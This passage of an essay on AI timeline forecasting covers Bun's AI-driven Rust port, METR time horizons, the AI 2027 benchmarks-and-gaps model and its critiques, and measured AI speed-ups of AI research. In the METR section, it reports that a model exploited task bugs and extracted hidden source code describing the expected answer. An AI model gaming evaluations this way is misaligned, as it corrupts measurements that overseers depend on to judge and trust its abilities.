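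The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, in four groups, which translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Each change went through two reviews meant to find faults. None of the code compiled at first, so Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing about 1,600 compiler errors. In early May, Sumner still thought he would very likely throw the new code away, although it passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests, as devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reported. (The 960,000 figure may include the new code.) By 19 July, Willison (2026) had found the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on millions of devices.

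*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and that he used Fable 5 before its release. The estimate of a year is also his own. But the program is in everyday use, which is much harder to dismiss than a benchmark score.

The job suited AI unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do. The compiler and the tests could find most mistakes without a person. Many copies of Claude could translate separate pieces of the code at the same time. Sumner, who knew the program better than anyone, designed the process and could approve the result himself, so the work didn't have to wait for reviewers as it did at the company with the "2x mandate".

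The port therefore rules out one version of the hard-remaining-problem view, that AI can't complete a very large job in a real product. It is much weaker evidence about judgement, because Claude never had to decide what was worth building. It also shows that simple counts can misrepresent AI's contribution. In data like those of Demirer and colleagues, a year of a team's work would appear as a huge number of commits and perhaps one release, while Bun's users would see the same features and fewer crashes.

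How far a forecaster should move their date after Bun depends on how much other work people can make checkable in the same way. Companies could make a lot of software checkable by having AI write tests for programs that lack them. Such tests would help less with the questions Kirgis and colleagues set, where much of the job was working out what would count as a good answer.

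## Timeline models that combine trends with gaps

Some forecasters combine trends and obstacles in one calculation. They extend a measured trend as far as they trust it, list what an AI system would still lack at that point, and add time for each item. They most often use the trend in METR's time horizon for software tasks.

### The time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed four times in five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length by how long a human expert needs, not by how long the model runs. People first do the tasks while being timed. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task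 length. The horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth by early 2026 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which companies scaled up from a small base. Growth will probably slow again once reinforcement learning uses a large share of their computing budgets.

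To turn a doubling time into a date, a forecaster needs a starting point and a target. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. If the target is a month of work (167 hours), the horizon has to double 5.4 times. The starting date in the table is April 2026.

| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 7 months | Date if each takes 4 months |
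|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 5.4 | Mid-2029 | Early 2028 |
| One year of work | 9.0 | Mid-2031 | Spring 2029 |
| Ten years of work | 12.3 | Mid-2033 | Spring 2030 |

The choice of target horizon matters about as much as the doubling time, and nobody has measured how long a horizon AI would need to replace programmers, let alone all other workers.

The starting point is also getting harder to measure. METR warned in 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Few of those tasks took people that long, so when a model passed nearly all of them, METR had to guess the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. Cheating added to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that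 described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The trend therefore describes research less well than it describes work that a computer can check.

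### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

The best-known attempt to allow for this difference is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The forecast estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder. By its definition, the company must be able to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A superhuman coder doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running, so it could arrive well before AGI.

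The "benchmarks and gaps" model starts with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. The forecasters count it as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they think the best human could average with eight hours per problem. The best score in early 2025 was about 0.6. They fitted a logistic curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling of around 2, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Eli Lifland then used his judgement to widen that estimate to an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031.

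An AI that saturates RE-Bench still works on small programs, with clear instructions and a score it can check at any time. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic list seven gaps between such an AI and a superhuman coder, and measure each in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Two professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave their own estimates.

| Gap | Lifland: median (80% range) | Jurkovic: median | FutureSearch: median |
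|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| No tests or scores to check against | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown gaps | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
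| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The model adds the gaps together because each milestone includes all the earlier ones. The median of the total is somewhat higher than the sum of the medians, since the ranges extend much further above the medians than below them. Unknown gaps make up 13% of Lifland's sum, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's.

Some of these numbers come from data, such as the time horizon trend, but others are mostly guesses. To estimate the gap for work without tests or scores, Lifland started with how much models lose on RE-Bench when they can't make several attempts and keep the best, which he valued at 1 to 18 months of progress. He guessed that this change was only 5–50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, which multiplies the gap by 2 to 10. He also guessed that earlier milestones would already have closed 50–90% of the gap. An AI model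 combined these ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, and he accepted the result because it seemed roughly right.

FutureSearch expected closing this gap to take three times as long. Its forecasters noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times an hour. Agents that rely on such frequent feedback may do badly on tasks that don't provide it.

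The last step accounts for AI speeding up the research. Lifland assumed that once RE-Bench was saturated, algorithms would improve 5–60% faster than in 2024, and that once a superhuman coder existed, they would improve 8.5 times as fast as in 2024. In between, the speed-up grows exponentially with the share of the gaps that AI has crossed. Growth in computing power, which he counted as the other half of AI progress, doesn't speed up.

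With his middle values, this turns 42.5 months of progress into about 26 calendar months. His range for RE-Bench implies saturation around late 2026, and his median for the superhuman coder was December 2028. So the gaps account for a little over half of the wait from April 2025, even after the speed-up. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

The speed-up also makes the date surprisingly insensitive to missing items. Doubling Lifland's allowance for unknown gaps adds 5.5 months to the progress required, but only about three months of calendar time. The model assumes that most gaps will behave like milestones, which AI can help people reach sooner. That is reasonable if the unknown gaps are ordinary engineering. But if one of them needs an idea that AI can't help people find, and the idea takes five years, it would add the full five years to the timeline.

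### Objections and revisions

Lifland and Jurkovic also ran a simpler model, which extends the time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set the required horizon at ten years of work and Jurkovic at six weeks. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

A pseudonymous critic who worked through the code thought this curve had far too little support. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The starting horizon therefore barely matters. A horizon of 15 minutes grows to ten years of work in 37 months, and a horizon of 15 seconds would do so in 41. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the lower start would add more than two years.

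Lifland answers that anyone who assumes a much lower starting horizon should also give a lower chance of faster-than-exponential growth, because the arguments for such growth are stronger at long horizons. In May 2025 he changed the model so that such growth becomes more likely as horizons lengthen. He also allowed for diminishing returns to research, which had a bigger effect than the first change. Together, his changes moved the simple model's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the benchmarks and gaps model's median from December 2028 to March 2030.

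The forecasters also agreed with the critic that the ceiling for RE-Bench was a guess, though they preferred a fitted curve to none, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench. In December 2025 they disclosed a bug in the speed-up step. If AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, they intended the multiplier at the halfway point to be 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The bug made the median forecast about nine months too early.

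None of these corrections deals with the objection in *Comments on AI 2027* that people are bad at working out what a task requires, so new gaps appear once AI has crossed the old ones. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from AGI than RE-Bench is from superhuman coding, but admits that chess is an awkward precedent. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters largely accept the date for RE-Bench and disagree about what comes after it. Allowing for unknown gaps is the right response to the objection, but 5.5 months is a small allowance in a field where people once wrongly expected driverless cars within five years.

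The AI Futures Project published a replacement model on December 31, 2025. The August 2026 version, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasts when an "Automated Coder" (roughly, an AI that can take over all of a company's programming) will arrive. It combines three methods, and each forecaster chooses how to weight them. One method starts from uplift, meaning how much AI already speeds up people's work, so it relies less on a list of missing abilities. The new version also accounts for the time needed to train a model with each improvement, which makes a very sudden acceleration less likely. The dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

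### How the forecasts have tracked

In February 2026 the group estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project (2026) adds in its comments that this estimate may have been too low, because uplift is so hard to measure. The August update put the pace at 70–90%.

In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. At 90%, it would arrive around May 2027. These dates are rough because much of the scenario's progress comes from a late acceleration, and slow progress in 2025 is weak evidence about whether that will happen.

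Forecasts moved later during 2025. In addition to the changes in Lifland's models, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and around 2030 by that November. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen's least accurate predictions in the 2025 forecasting survey were for RE-Bench, the benchmark from which the gaps model starts. They had expected a higher score than the actual 1.13.

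Forecasting errors in 2026 have instead been underestimates. A METR researcher published forecasts for the year on 14 January. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

All these models depend on AI accelerating its own development, and the best evidence on that comes from inside the companies. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's index of benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very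 uncertain about that share. On those figures, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The speed-up is larger than informed people expected. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi puts the new figure several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

There are several reasons to treat it cautiously. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence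 METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the estimate could be partly true without contradicting the smaller figure. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.7 times as fast. Even if that 45% took no time at all, the overall speedup would be only about 1.8 times.

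OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

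OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team. If 60 people with the agents do as much work as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Research also depends on computing power, so the overall pace of research should rise by less than that.

Naam reads the company data as evidence against fast timelines. He calculates that AI's 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, and the horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while an expert in the area can be up to ten times as fast.

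A constant gap of this kind would only delay a forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the benchmark trend can't be used to forecast when research will be automated. But OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the models could be improving much faster than their slowly rising success rate suggests. Testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks would settle the question.

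I think the evidence so far supports a speedup of somewhat less than 2x, mostly on work that people can check. It doesn't support the 8.5x multiplier that Lifland expects from a superhuman coder.

### Newman's indicators

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025) listed indicators that people outside AI companies could watch. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, AI hasn't drastically changed the world by 2035. Even in his fast scenario, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

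He thought that if AGI was only a few years away, most of the indicators would show major progress in 2025 and nearly all would in 2026. The second column is our assessment of six of the indicators.

| Sign of a short timeline | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unambiguously superhuman scores on very hard benchmarks | Yes, on FrontierMath |
| Reasoning extends to tasks without clear right answers | Partly, judging by METR's tests |
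| People use agents for longer and longer real tasks | Yes in programming, as with Bun |
| AI adapts to a job as a new employee would | Not yet, at least at Epoch AI |
| A larger model improves on many fronts at once | Arguably, with Anthropic's Mythos |
| A breakthrough as big as o1 every year, preferably in continual learning | None that is clearly in continual learning |

Most of the signs that have appeared are ones that someone counting milestones would watch. The missing signs involve judgement and learning on the job, the areas where Newman expected obstacles. He acknowledged that superhuman speed and breadth might make up for one or two weaknesses.

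His slow scenario includes AI that doubles the speed of the people looking for breakthroughs but finds none itself, so a speed-up of about twofold is not enough to tell his scenarios apart. A speed-up that kept growing, or agents that began to supply the key ideas, would be more informative.

### Limits on money, chips and researchers

Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that the arrival date of AGI also depends on how long companies can keep increasing their spending on AI. Training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of compute about three times as effective each year, for a combined annual gain of about twelvefold. He expected this growth to continue until about 2028, when the largest training runs would cost around $10 billion.

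The next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that would require trillions. At the rate chips were then selling, AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many but would struggle to make 50 times as many. Research also gets harder once people have made the easier discoveries, and Todd doubted that the number of good researchers could keep doubling every one to three years.

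He concluded that growth in these inputs would probably slow between 2028 and 2032. If AI hasn't begun to do much of the research by then, the chance of AGI in any given year should fall. He considered transformative AI by around 2030 and a marked slowdown about equally likely, though his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

The size of the slowdown is less clear. Todd calculated that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years instead of two and a half. That seems to be a mistake, because two gains of 50% combine to 125% growth a year, and at that rate the advance would take seven or eight years. The 14-year figure is about right if the two together improve by only 50% a year.

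Lifland and Jurkovic included a milder version of this argument, with growth in computing power halving from 2029. A slowdown matters most to people who think AGI requires a new idea. They have no trend to extrapolate for when that idea will be found, but the number of people and experiments devoted to finding it has been growing very fast, and each year of that growth improves the odds. If the growth stops around 2030 and the problem is still unsolved, they should expect a longer wait than the search so far would suggest. AI systems that do research could make up for a shortage of human researchers, but they would also need chips and electricity.
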